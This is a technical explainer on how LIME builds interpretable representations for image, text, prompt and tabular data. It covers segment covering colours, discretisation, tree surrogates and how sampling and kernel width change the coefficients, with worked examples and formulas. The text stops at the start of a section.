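The default is to cover a segment with the average colour of its own pixels. A patch of clear sky or blurred background is already close to its average, so covering it changes almost nothing. If a segment is uniform, two on/off vectors that differ only in that segment produce the same input.

An object's outline also stays visible wherever a segment boundary runs along it, because neighbouring segments have different average colours. Covering hides the least when segments are small, because pixels close together tend to be alike. With one pixel per segment, covering everything would leave the image unchanged. Sokol and Flach show a photograph split into 17, 51 and 71 segments, and even with every segment covered it looks more like a mosaic of the original than a blank.

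Sokol and Flach illustrate these faults with a photograph of a dog in snow, which the Inception v3 network labels "Eskimo dog". They cut the photograph into 11 segments, covered all but one, and ran the network again. An earlier draft of their paper, *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (2020), gives slightly different figures. The table shows the probability of "Eskimo dog" in both versions.

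| Picture | 2020 draft | 2024 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing covered | 83% | 84% |
| One segment visible, the rest in their mean colours | 77% | 78% |
| One segment visible, each of the rest in its own random colour | not reported | 56% |
| One segment visible, the rest black | 9% | 15% |

Covering ten of the eleven segments with mean colours lowers the probability by only six percentage points. Random colours remove the original colours but keep the outlines, and the probability is still 56%. Black also hides the outlines between covered segments, and the probability drops to 15%. This is one photograph and one draw of random colours, but it suggests that the outlines alone help the network a good deal.

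Much of the drop for black comes from the network switching to a similar breed of dog. Sokol and Flach's paper on LIMEtree lists the network's top three classes for the black-covered picture as 59% Siberian husky, 17% chihuahua and 9% Eskimo dog. These three breeds total 85%, so the visible segment still contains plenty of evidence of a dog.

The covering also changes the explanation. Sokol and Flach ran LIME twice on this photograph with the same on/off vectors, so only the covering differed. With mean colours, the two most important segments, numbers 3 and 7, had coefficients of 0.409 and 0.326. With black, they had 0.299 and 0.332, which reverses their order. Segment 3's coefficient is larger with mean colours, although both coefficients would be expected to be smaller if mean colours simply hid less. A likely reason is that segment 3 is nearly sufficient by itself when the rest of the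 picture is only blurred, but needs support from other segments when most of the picture is black.

Segments 3 and 7 are next to each other, and what they show overlaps. With mean colours and only segment 3 visible, "Eskimo dog" gets 77%. Uncovering segment 7 as well raises this to 81%, a gain of only 0.04, compared with segment 7's coefficient of 0.326. The coefficient is an average, so segment 7 must add much more in other copies, presumably those in which segment 3 is covered. LIME gives these two pictures little weight when it fits the coefficients. At the default kernel width, a copy with one of 11 segments visible has a weight of about 0.02, while a copy with half of them visible has about 0.5. Still, a user who reads 0.326 as the amount segment 7 adds will be wrong about a picture in which segment 3 is already visible.

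The running example shows how a poor covering can mislead even when the surrogate fits perfectly. Suppose the probabilities given earlier came from black coverings, and LIME now covers the ball with its mean colour. The result is a flat yellow-green disc that still looks rather like a tennis ball. Let the black box give "tennis ball" 0.80 with only the ball covered and 0.60 with both segments covered, and leave the other two rows at 0.90 and 0.70. The fitted equation is then

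$$g(z') = 0.60 + 0.10\,z'_1 + 0.20\,z'_2$$

The surrogate reproduces all four rows exactly, so its R-squared is 1, yet it ranks the dog's face above the ball. Measuring fidelity on the copies can't detect this problem, because the surrogate correctly describes the effect of the covering.

Sokol and Flach use the same reasoning to question LIME's best-known example, in which Ribeiro and his co-authors found that a classifier separating wolves from huskies relied on snow. A patch of snow covered with its mean colour, off-white, still looks like snow, so covering it may hardly change the output. This is a good reason to distrust an explanation that gives snow no importance, but a weaker reason to distrust one that gives it a lot, because a covering that looks like snow should make snow seem less important than it is. Ribeiro and his co-authors had also chosen training photographs in which the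 wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, which gave independent reason to believe the explanation.

### An experiment with colours and segment sizes

To see whether the Eskimo dog was typical, Sokol and Flach drew 100 square photographs at random from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and resized them to 256 by 256 pixels. They divided each one into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 segments with SLIC, an algorithm that clusters pixels by colour. Then they covered a growing number of segments, from none to all, with 20 random patterns at each step. They compared eight coverings: black, white, red, green, blue, pink, the mean colour, and a separate random colour for each segment. The black box was Inception v3, and the measure was the squared change in the probability of the class that it had ranked first for the original picture:

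$$\text{SE} = \bigl(f_c(x) - f_c(z)\bigr)^2$$

For the Eskimo dog, this comes to $(0.84 - 0.78)^2 = 0.0036$ with mean colours and $(0.84 - 0.15)^2 \approx 0.48$ with black.

The journal version repeats the experiment on a larger scale, with 100 patterns at each step and 11 coverings. The added coverings are further kinds of random colour, such as one random colour for all the segments of a photograph. The number of photographs varies with the number of segments, because SLIC could not divide every photograph into the number requested.

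Covering segments with their mean colour changed the top class's probability less than any other covering, and the gap widened as the number of segments rose from 5 to 40. The other coverings differed little from one another at every segment size. Giving each segment its own random colour changed the probability slightly less than using a single colour, as one would expect if outlines help, but the difference was negligible. Sokol and Flach conclude that explainers should avoid mean colour.

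The comparison between colours is fair because it used the same photographs and segmentations for every covering. It is good evidence that mean colour leaves more usable information in the picture, but much weaker evidence that black or pink removes information properly. A photograph full of black patches is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the probability may fall because the network behaves erratically on such pictures rather than because the information it uses is missing. A covering that happened to push every picture towards some unrelated class would score very well on this measure, as would one that turned Eskimo dogs into Siberian huskies. Retraining the network on covered photographs would put such pictures in its training data, but LIME would then be explaining a different network.

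The results are also averages over many photographs. Sokol and Flach point out that white works about as well as black overall but may be a poor choice for the dog in the snow, and that results may differ with another data set or network. They recommend testing the covering before relying on it, case by case if the pictures vary a lot. One practical test is to run LIME with two or three coverings and distrust any segment whose coefficient changes a lot.

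### What theory predicts for images

Garreau and Mardaoui study image models simple enough that a good explanation is obvious. They prove that LIME's coefficients approach fixed values as the number of copies grows, and they derive a formula for those values. The guarantee is very loose. At the default kernel width, the required number of copies includes a factor of $e^{64}$, or about $6 \times 10^{27}$. Far fewer were enough in their experiments on simple models, where 1,000 copies gave results close to the formula's values.

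With a very large kernel width, every copy has a weight of 1, and the coefficient of segment $j$ becomes

$$w_j = 2\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f_c(z) \mid z'_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f_c(z)]\bigr)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all copies. When the formula includes the condition $z'_j = 1$, the average is only over copies with segment $j$ visible. Since each segment is visible in half the copies, $w_j$ equals the average output with the segment visible minus the average output with it covered. For the ball in the running example, this is $0.80 - 0.05 = 0.75$, which matches the fitted coefficient. Garreau and Mardaoui note that the coefficient may be close to zero for an important segment if its covering resembles the original.

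One of their models is a shape detector. It outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise. Suppose LIME covers segments with black and the shape lies across $p$ segments. With one of them covered, the output is always 0. With that one visible, the output is 1 only if the other $p - 1$ are visible too, which has a probability of $1/2^{p-1}$. So each segment gets a coefficient of about

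$$w_j \approx \frac{1}{2^{p-1}}$$

Small segments cause problems even when the covering hides everything beneath it. A shape inside one segment gets a coefficient of 1. If the segmentation cuts the shape into four, each piece gets 0.125, even though covering any one of them still takes the output from 1 to 0. If the black box also responded to a patch of background with a steady effect of 0.2, that patch would rank above all four pieces.

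Their other example is a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value $x_u$ by a number $a_u$ and adds up the results. If $\bar{x}_u$ is the value of the same pixel after covering, switching on segment $j$ always changes the output by

$$w_j = \sum_{u \in \text{segment } j} a_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u)$$

Replacing the segment with black makes $\bar{x}_u$ 0, so the coefficient is the segment's whole contribution to the output. If the mean colour is used instead, the coefficient includes only the contribution of variation around that mean. When the model gives all pixels in the segment equal weight, so $a_u$ is constant there, the differences cancel and the coefficient is zero, however much the output depends on the segment's colour.

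The previous section described two networks, one that recognised a tennis ball by its colour and another that recognised it by its seam. Filling the ball's segment with black hides both clues. Filling it with its mean colour removes the seam but keeps most of the colour, so the segment should get a large coefficient for the seam network and a small one for the colour network. The difference would be less clear in real networks, which aren't linear. Mean colour still tests how much the detail inside a segment matters, but LIME's users usually read the coefficient as the importance of the whole segment.

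Garreau and Mardaoui also found in experiments that, for sufficiently smooth models, LIME's coefficient for a segment is close to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. A pixel's integrated gradient adds up how steeply the output responds to that pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one.

### Different segments and different coverings

The result for shapes that span several segments supports keeping whole objects together. *LIMEcraft* lets a user outline an object, such as a skin lesion or a car, before a clustering algorithm divides the picture. Semantic segmentation models, which assign each pixel to a category such as "dog" or "grass", can do something similar without a user. More recent models such as Meta's Segment Anything can outline objects without a fixed list of categories. Sokol and Flach think semantic segmentation and user-drawn outlines tend to work better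 than contrast-based segments. They also suggest merging the pieces of the background into one feature, even where they don't touch.

For the shape detector, joining four pieces into one replaces four coefficients of 0.125 with a single coefficient of 1. For a real network, the benefit of joining pieces depends on whether the network relies on the same objects that people see. If it relies on a watermark in the corner or the texture of a small patch of fur, there may be no matching segment, and the explanation would be easier to read but no more accurate. A reasonable compromise is to begin with whole objects and subdivide the ones with large coefficients.

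*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes LIME-G, which fills covered segments with more realistic content from an image generator and leaves the rest of LIME unchanged. This reduces the risk that the network is reacting to an unnatural picture. But the generator predicts the missing content from what is still visible. If LIME covers half of the ball, the generator may paint that half back in, and the covering then fails much as mean colour does. If LIME covers the dog's face, the generator may paint grass or a different face, and the coefficient depends on which one it paints.

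Sokol and Flach discuss filling a segment with the expected background or covering it with another object. They note that both methods mostly require each segment to be a complete object, so realistic coverings depend on good segments.

### Deleting words

Deleting a word avoids the problem of choosing a colour, but it can still affect the other words. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, study classifiers that use TF-IDF, which scores each word by how often it occurs in the document and how rare it is in other documents, then rescales the scores so that their squares add up to 1. Because of the rescaling, deleting one word raises the scores of the others. In a document of 100 equally weighted words, each has a score of 0.10. After LIME deletes 50 of them, each remaining word has a score of about 0.14, so a classifier that uses only the score of "good" will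 respond more strongly to that word if it remains.

LIME's text software also deletes all occurrences of a word at once. If "good" appears ten times in a review, it has one on/off entry and one coefficient, even if the reviewer called the acting "good" and the plot "no good".

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME nevertheless gives sensible explanations of simple text classifiers when it draws enough copies. For small decision trees, the words that the prediction depends on get large coefficients. For a linear classifier, a word's coefficient is approximately the classifier's coefficient for that word multiplied by its TF-IDF score. The explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so LIME's explanation of a random forest is the average of its explanations of the individual trees.

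These results are reassuring, with two qualifications. First, the kernel width still matters. In one experiment, the coefficient of "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Second, both kinds of classifier work with the same units as LIME, single words without regard to order. Modern language models use word order, and a word's effect can depend entirely on its neighbours.

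Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that the review "not good" is positive. In this invented example, the probability is 0.10 for the full phrase, 0.90 for "good" alone, 0.40 for "not" alone, and 0.50 with both words deleted. If the four versions are weighted equally, "not" gets a coefficient of −0.45 and "good" gets +0.05. The coefficient for "good" averages its effect when "not" is present (−0.30) and when "not" is deleted (+0.40), so it describes neither case. Treating "not good" as a single feature gives an exact coefficient of $0.10 - 0.50 = -0.40$, but the user no longer learns how the two words interact.

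### Prompts to language models

The case for larger units is stronger with prompts. The prompt "Refunds are available within 30 days. We exclude sale items. Can I return a sale jacket?" has 15 distinct words and so 32,768 versions, many of them gibberish. If LIME deletes "exclude", the second sentence becomes "We sale items". If it deletes "sale", the word disappears from both the rule and the question, which is now about an ordinary jacket. With sentences as units, there are only eight versions, and nearly all of them are readable. Deleting the middle sentence directly tests whether the model's "no" depends on the rule about sale items.

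Deleting a whole sentence may leave an "it" or "this" in a later sentence with nothing to refer to. Deleting the question leaves the model with nothing to answer, so it is usually better to keep the question in every version. In a long prompt, a user can start by deleting whole paragraphs to find the ones that matter, then split those into sentences or phrases.

A language model also has no fixed list of classes whose probabilities LIME could record. If the software reveals the model's probabilities, one solution is to take the original answer and measure how likely the model would be to give it again after each altered prompt:

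$$s(z) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid z, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_T$ are the words or word pieces of the original answer, and $P$ is the probability the model assigns to each one given the altered prompt $z$ and the earlier part of the answer. LIME can then fit its linear equation to $s(z)$ as it would to a class probability.

If only the text of the answer is available, someone has to score how similar each new answer is to the original, and the coefficients depend on the scoring method. For example, "Yes, you can return the jacket" and "No, you cannot return the jacket" share most of their words, so a similarity score based on shared words would stay high, and the rule about sale items would look unimportant.

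## Why is it harder to build interpretable features for tabular data?

LIME switches features off, which is hard to do with tabular data. A review with one word deleted is still a review, but a loan applicant always has a particular income. Setting that income to zero doesn't remove the feature, because zero is also a very informative value. Most models for tables also require a value for every feature. However, tabular features often already have names that people understand, such as income and years in the current job, and Sokol and Flach point out that such data may not need an interpretable representation at all.

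So LIME needs another meaning for 0. It could be "any value except the applicant's own", which works for categories such as occupation but is too strict for numbers. Sokol and Flach's example is a product with 70 g of sugar per 100 g. If only exactly 70 g counts as a 1, then 71 g counts as a 0, just as 0 g and 100 g do. A person would think of a range instead, such as "high sugar content".

### From numbers to ranges to on/off features

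The usual construction has two steps. The first, discretisation, cuts each numerical feature into ranges. By default, LIME cuts at the quartiles of the training data, which gives four ranges that each hold about a quarter of the cases. The second, binarisation, codes a value as 1 if it falls in the same range as the explained case and 0 if it falls in any other range.

Suppose a black box estimates the probability that a bank will approve a loan, using only the applicant's income and years in their current job. The applicant earns $75,000 and has been in the job for 12 years. Splitting each feature into three ranges gives nine cells. Each cell has an invented probability, which stands for the black box's average output there.

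| | Income below $30,000 | $30,000 to $60,000 | Above $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years in the job | 0.20 | 0.60 | **0.90** |
| 2 to 10 years | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Less than 2 years | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The applicant is in the top right cell. Discretisation already loses information, because everyone in that cell gets the same code, whether they earn $61,000 or $300,000. If the black box's predictions differ between those two incomes, no explanation in terms of these ranges can show it.

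Binarisation then loses more. With income written first, the applicant's cell becomes (1, 1), and the other eight cells share three codes:

| Code | Meaning | Cells | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Same income range, same years range | 1 | 0.90 |
| (1, 0) | Same income range, different years range | 2 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | Different income range, same years range | 2 | 0.40 |
| (0, 0) | Both ranges different | 4 | 0.30 |

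Someone with more than 10 years in the job gets the code (0, 1) whether their income is low or middle. The black box predicts 0.20 for the person with a low income and 0.60 for the person with a middle income, but the surrogate has to give both the same estimate because their codes are identical.

This does the most harm when the explained case is in a middle range. For an applicant with a middle income and 2 to 10 years in the job, switching income off means either a lower income, which reduces the probability from 0.55 to 0.20, or a higher one, which raises it to 0.60. These average 0.40, so the middle range appears to raise the probability. With one case per cell, LIME's linear equation gives the middle range a coefficient of +0.10, which an applicant could easily read as a reason not to earn more.

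LIME also reuses the same ranges for every case in a data set. Sokol and Flach compare this to segmenting one picture and laying the same segments over unrelated pictures. They recommend new ranges for each explained case, because ranges that match the black box's behavior well in one region may match it badly in another. They also suggest giving each range both a lower and an upper limit, because a range such as "above $60,000" includes incomes far beyond any in the data, where the black box may behave strangely.

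### Turning a 0 back into a number

In a deterministic representation, each on/off vector corresponds to exactly one input, and each input to exactly one vector. Once someone has fixed the segments and the covering colour, the vector (1, 0) for the picture of the dog means one specific image, with the ball visible and the face covered. Text works in the same way as long as the software remembers the order of the words. (Segments that already have the covering colour are an exception.)

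For the loan, (1, 0) describes every applicant who earns more than $60,000 and has been in the job for 10 years or less. The black box can't take that description as input, so LIME has to generate an applicant who fits it. For the 0, it picks one of the other ranges at random and draws a number from it. For the 1, it draws a number from the applicant's own range. Even (1, 1) may therefore produce someone who earns $140,000 and has been in the job for 25 years, so the explanation applies to the applicant's cell rather than to the applicant.

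Sources differ on how LIME draws the number. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes a uniform draw within the range. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, the algorithm takes a mean and a variance for each range, and Sokol and Flach mention a truncated Gaussian (a bell curve cut off at the ends of the range) fitted to the training cases. In every version, two runs with identical on/off vectors can query the black box about different people and produce different coefficients.

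Working in the other direction partly solves this problem. The sampler draws incomes and years directly, the black box scores the resulting applicants, and the software then translates each applicant into an on/off vector. This translation needs no random choices, because every income falls into exactly one range, but the representation is still not deterministic, since two applicants with different predicted probabilities can get the same vector. Sokol and Flach prove in their LIMETREE paper that a surrogate can match the black box completely only if the recoding is one-to-one, so the guarantee LIMETREE has for images does not extend to tables recoded this way.

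The drawback of sampling the original features is that the sampler has to stay near the explained case, but not too near. If it draws only incomes between $70,000 and $80,000 and job tenures of 11 to 13 years, every copy gets the code (1, 1) and the regression can't estimate any effects. A 2022 paper by Sokol and colleagues describes tutorial materials that cover two samplers for tables, one that draws from a Gaussian and another, mixup, that blends existing cases to make new ones.

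Drawing on/off vectors doesn't keep the copies very close either. Sokol and Flach say this sampling has "implicit locality" because the vectors are defined relative to the explained case. But *Explainability Fact Sheets* observes that the sample looks more global than local, and that LIME relies on its weights to correct this. A simple calculation supports the second view. *Explaining the Explainer* describes LIME as choosing ranges uniformly at random, so with four ranges per feature, each feature stays in the explained case's range in only a quarter of the copies. With ten features, an average copy keeps 2.5 of them, and only about one copy in a million keeps all ten. By comparison, an image copy made with fair coin flips keeps half of its segments on average.

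### The coefficients depend on how many cases fall in each cell

Sokol and Flach work out what a linear surrogate does with features of this kind. Their version of LIME is a bare one, ordinary least squares without a penalty. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of sampled cases with the code $(i, j)$, and $\bar y_{ij}$ the black box's average output for them. All cases with the same code get the same estimate, so the coefficients can't affect how much the outputs vary around $\bar y_{ij}$. Fitting the equation therefore means minimising

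$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\bigl(\bar y_{ij} - w_0 - w_1 i - w_2 j\bigr)^2$$

Setting the three derivatives to zero, and dividing each equation by the number of cases in it, gives

$$w_0 + \frac{n_{11}+n_{10}}{N}\,w_1 + \frac{n_{11}+n_{01}}{N}\,w_2 = \bar y$$

$$w_0 + w_1 + \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}}\,w_2 = \bar y_{\text{income on}}$$

$$w_0 + \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{01}}\,w_1 + w_2 = \bar y_{\text{years on}}$$

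Here $N$ is the total number of cases and $\bar y$ is the average output over all cases. In each of the other two equations, the average on the right covers only the cases with that equation's feature on. The black box affects the calculation only through these averages, but the counts appear in every equation.

To see what the counts do, it helps to solve for $w_1$. The equations imply that the errors add up to zero among the cases with years on, and also among those with years off. This fixes $w_0 + w_2$ and $w_0$ in terms of $w_1$. Substituting both into the income equation gives

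$$w_1 = \frac{h_1(\bar y_{11} - \bar y_{01}) + h_0(\bar y_{10} - \bar y_{00})}{h_1 + h_0}$$

$$h_1 = \frac{n_{11}n_{01}}{n_{11}+n_{01}}, \qquad h_0 = \frac{n_{10}n_{00}}{n_{10}+n_{00}}$$

The coefficient for income is an average of two effects, with weights that depend on the counts. Being in the top income range adds $0.90 - 0.40 = 0.50$ for people with more than 10 years in the job, and $0.50 - 0.30 = 0.20$ for everyone else. Swapping the two features in the same formula gives the coefficient for years, whose two effects are 0.40 and 0.10.

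If each of the nine grid cells holds one case, the counts for (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) are 1, 2, 2 and 4. Then $h_1 = 2/3$ and $h_0 = 4/3$, so the smaller effect gets two thirds of the weight. A sampler that draws more cases near the applicant might produce counts of 4, 2, 2 and 1, which swaps the weights. The last row shows a lopsided sample.

| Counts for (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | Income coefficient | Years coefficient |
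|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4, 2, 2, 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4, 4, 1, 4 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The black box and its four averages are the same in all three rows, but the income coefficient rises by a third from the first row to the second, and years in the job becomes the more important feature in the third.

The counts matter because the two features interact, as with the picture of the dog. If a high income added the same amount regardless of years in the job, the counts would make no difference as long as the averages stayed the same. In practice the averages would change too, because a 0 covers several ranges. If three quarters of the (0, 1) cases had low incomes rather than half, their average would be 0.30 instead of 0.40. For images, coin flips give every combination of segments the same expected count, but tables have no such obvious default, and a reader can't work out the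 counts from the coefficients alone. Weights from a proximity kernel have the same effect as counts.

When the equation has an intercept, cases coded (0, 0) can influence the other coefficients too. Sokol and Flach say that these cases can influence only the intercept, but their own formula shows otherwise. If $\bar y_{00}$ were 0.50 instead of 0.30, the income coefficient in the first row would fall from 0.30 to 0.17. Without an intercept, the surrogate's estimate for (0, 0) is always zero, so those cases have no influence on the fit.

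They are right, though, that someone who controls the sample can manipulate the explanation. As an example, they divide a square of 24 evenly spaced points into two different grids, one based on quantiles and the other on the black box's classes. After they add six points to the second grid, the explained cell holds half of the points in its column and a third of those in its row in both grids. If the average outputs for that row and column also match, a linear surrogate without an intercept gives the same explanation for both, even though one grid follows the black box's boundary much better than the other.

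They conclude that using more than three ranges per feature won't necessarily help. Binarisation merges everything outside the range that contains the explained sample, so only the edges of that range matter. The other cuts still matter if LIME draws its copies by picking ranges at random, because they affect how often each part of the data appears.

The recoding also limits how accurate any surrogate can be. With the nine cells weighted equally, the linear equation has an RMSE of 0.168. Adding an interaction term removed all of the error for the picture of the dog, but here it only reduces the RMSE to 0.155. The remaining error comes from giving different cells the same code, so no surrogate that uses these codes can remove it.

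### Ranges learnt by a decision tree

Quartiles depend only on how the cases are distributed. If a black box approves most people above $52,000 and the quartile cuts are at $45,000 and $70,000, the range between them includes both people it would approve and people it would refuse. Sokol and Flach recommend choosing the cuts by looking at the black box's outputs, so that cases in the same range get similar ones. A decision tree does this by repeatedly splitting the cases at the threshold that makes the outputs within each group most alike. Its final groups, the leaves, serve as the cells.

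In the loan example, a tree with four leaves could group the nine cells like this:

| Leaf | Outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Income below $30,000 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Higher income, less than 2 years | 0.35, 0.40 | 0.375 |
| Higher income, 2 to 10 years | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.575 |
| Higher income, more than 10 years | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.75 |

The tree's mean squared error is 0.006, compared with 0.024 for the four on/off codes. The tree splits low incomes from the rest because that is where the outputs change most, and it doesn't use a leaf for differences in job tenure among people with low incomes. However, it estimates 0.75 for the applicant whose prediction is being explained, where the black box gives 0.90, while the on/off codes put her in a cell of her own. Splitting the last group at $60,000 to add a fifth leaf would correct this and reduce the error to 0.001. The sample has to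 be local because a tree that treats all cases equally can be inaccurate for the one being explained.

To compare the two approaches on real data, Sokol and Flach measure how uniform the cells are. For classification they use Gini impurity. If $p_c$ is the share of cases in a cell $H$ that belong to class $c$, then

$$L_G(H) = \sum_c p_c(1 - p_c)$$

A cell whose cases all belong to one class scores 0, and one with eight approvals and two refusals scores $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. For numerical outputs, the score is the mean squared error around the cell's average, as in the loan example. The overall score is the average of the cells' scores, weighted by the number of cases in each cell, and lower is better.

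The experiments used the wine and Wisconsin breast cancer data sets for classification, and Boston house prices and diabetes for regression. Each method had a global variant, with one set of cuts for the whole data set, and a local one, with separate cuts for each case. The local cuts used only cases whose distance from that case was at most 30% of the largest distance between any two cases in the data. The experiments scored the quartile ranges both before and after the on/off coding, and varied the number of leaves in the trees.

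On all four data sets, trees produced more uniform cells than the quartile method and needed far fewer of them to reach a similar score, especially in the local variant. For the two regression data sets, they report how many leaves a tree needed to beat the quartile ranges even before binarisation had merged any of them:

| Data set | Variant | Quartile cells in use | Tree leaves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
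| House prices | Global | 441 | 80 |
| House prices | Local | up to 337 | 64 |
| Diabetes | Global | 428 | 224 |
| Diabetes | Local | up to 245 | 112 |

A tree is almost guaranteed to win, because it chooses its cuts to optimise the kind of score that the experiment measures, and Sokol and Flach scored it on the same cases they had used to fit it. The number of cells is more informative. The house price data contain only 506 cases and the diabetes data 442, so the global quartile grids have close to one case per cell. A cell with a single case has no error by definition, which makes the quartile ranges look better than they are. The trees matched the grids on house prices with about six cases per leaf, but on diabetes they needed a leaf for every two cases, which is too many for a readable summary.

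The experiment also had no black box. Sokol and Flach used the data sets' true classes and values in place of a model's outputs, and argue that this doesn't affect the experiment's validity. This is a reasonable way to compare how well two kinds of cells can follow a pattern of labels. But true values contain noise that a trained model would partly smooth out, so imitating a model could take quite a different number of leaves. The results support learning ranges from outputs, but they don't show how faithful the resulting explanations would be.

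### Fitting the tree to the original features

If a tree can learn the ranges, it can also be the surrogate. Its rules, such as "income above $60,000 and more than 10 years in the job", are readable because they refer to the original features. The tree finds the ranges as it learns to imitate the black box, so nobody has to choose them beforehand. It needs no on/off codes, so it can keep low and middle incomes apart when the black box treats them differently. The sampler draws ordinary applicants, so nobody has to turn a 0 back into an income.

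A linear surrogate can also use the original features, but its coefficient for income would then be a change in probability per dollar, which is hard to compare with a change per year in the job. An extra dollar would also have the same effect at every income in the neighbourhood. In the tree, that effect can vary with income, and the tree can also represent the interaction that made the linear coefficients depend on the counts.

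Some loss remains, because everyone in a leaf gets the same estimate. Sokol and Flach suggest in their LIMEtree paper that the tree can overfit the local sample, growing until it matches the sampled cases almost exactly. The tree then has high fidelity on those cases, but it may do less well on new ones, and it gets harder to read with every split.

Trees are also a poor match for some black boxes. Each split compares one feature with one threshold, so the boundaries run parallel to the axes. If a bank's model refuses anyone whose debt exceeds half their income, the boundary is a diagonal line, and a tree can only approximate it with a staircase. The thresholds may not mean much to people either. A cut at $58,312 may fit the black box best, but $60,000 would be easier for an applicant to use and nearly as accurate.

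## How far do sampling and neighbourhood size change the explanation?

Two people who run LIME on the same photograph can get different coefficients because they drew different random copies, or because they chose different kernel widths. Drawing more copies reduces the differences caused by the random draw, but not those caused by the kernel width.

### Random variation between runs

Suppose LIME draws eight copies of the picture of the dog and the ball by flipping a fair coin for each segment, weights them equally and uses no penalty. If each of the four versions appears twice, the face's coefficient for "golden retriever" is +0.265, as calculated earlier. This is the average of the face's effects with the ball in view (0.03) and covered (0.50). Another draw might contain three copies of each version with the ball and one of each version without it. The 0.03 then counts for more, and the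 coefficient falls to about 0.15. If the counts are reversed, it rises to about 0.38.

With $n$ copies, the standard deviation of this coefficient from run to run is roughly

$$\frac{0.47}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

where 0.47 is the size of the interaction between the ball and the face. This gives 0.024 for 100 copies and 0.0024 for 10,000, so cutting the noise to a tenth takes a hundred times as many queries.

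As in the loan example, the counts matter only because the features interact, and a linear equation cannot represent interactions. Coefficients that vary between runs can therefore be a sign that the surrogate fits badly. With tabular data, there is another source of noise, because LIME also draws a random number from each range.

Setting the software's random seed makes every run identical, but only by repeating one draw, which could be the one that gives 0.15. DLIME is repeatable by design because it uses the explained input's neighbours in the training data instead of random copies. In tests by Bouyahia and Kalogeratos on eight tabular data sets, DLIME had a perfect stability score on every one, but its average fidelity was slightly below that of ordinary LIME.

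### Two ways to score stability

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos run an explainer $R$ times on the same input and compare every pair of coefficient vectors, $w^{(r)}$ and $w^{(s)}$, by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{r<s} \frac{w^{(r)} \cdot w^{(s)}}{\lVert w^{(r)}\rVert\,\lVert w^{(s)}\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that all the vectors point in the same direction. The cosine ignores their length, so doubling every coefficient doesn't change the score. It also depends mostly on the large coefficients. LIME's equal-weight and default-weight explanations of "golden retriever" have a cosine similarity of 0.91, even though the face's coefficient is 0.265 in one and 0.03 in the other.

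The other common score compares only the features that a user is likely to see. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of the $K$ most important features in two runs, their Jaccard index is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two lists of five features that share four of them score $4/6 \approx 0.67$. This index ignores the order of the features and the signs of their coefficients, so a feature could switch from raising the probability to lowering it without changing the score. The index can also drop when two features with nearly equal coefficients swap fifth and sixth place, although such a swap hardly matters.

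An explainer can get high scores on both measures and still be consistently wrong. For example, a program that returned the same five features for every input would score 1 on both.

### The same picture at four widths

The next table gives the coefficients for "golden retriever" at different kernel widths. All the fits use cosine distance and the square-root form of the kernel from LIME's image software, with no penalty. Each version of the picture appears equally often, so none of the differences come from sampling.

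| Kernel width | Weight with one segment covered | Weight with both covered | Ball's coefficient | Face's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (default) | 0.50 | 0.0003 | −0.77 | +0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.14 | −0.67 | +0.13 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.61 | −0.57 | +0.23 |
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | −0.535 | +0.265 |

At the default width, the picture with both segments covered has almost no weight. That picture is needed to measure the face's effect when the ball is covered, which is the difference between "only the face kept" and "neither kept". This leaves the face's effect when the ball is in view, which is 0.03.

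The 0.03 measures the face's effect with the ball in view, while 0.265 measures the face's average effect, so neither is an error. Using a million copies at a width of 0.25 would only make the 0.03 more precise.

The width has limited control over the neighbourhood when a picture has many segments. With 50 segments, fair coin flips cover about 25, and only about two copies in a billion have five or fewer covered. LIME's explanation therefore mostly describes half-covered pictures. Narrowing the width from 0.25 to 0.05 would give a copy with five segments covered a weight of 0.59 and a copy with half of them covered a weight of 0.00000004. But a sample of 5,000 would almost certainly contain no copies with five or fewer covered. The handful of copies with the fewest segments covered would determine the fit, and the ridge penalty, which doesn't shrink along with the weights, would pull the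 coefficients towards zero.

A theorem in *GLIME* shows how badly narrow widths can affect the guarantees. For coin-flip sampling with $d$ segments, LIME's coefficients are within $\epsilon$ of their limit with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of copies is of the order of

$$\epsilon^{-2}\, d^5\, 2^{4d}\, e^{4/\sigma^2} \log(4d/\delta)$$

For 11 segments, the factor $2^{4d}$ is about 18 trillion. Reducing the width $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.25 multiplies the whole bound by $e^{60}$, or about $10^{26}$. Like the earlier guarantee for images, this guarantee is very loose, but it explains why narrowing the neighbourhood makes the noise harder to reduce.

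### How a width can hide a real effect

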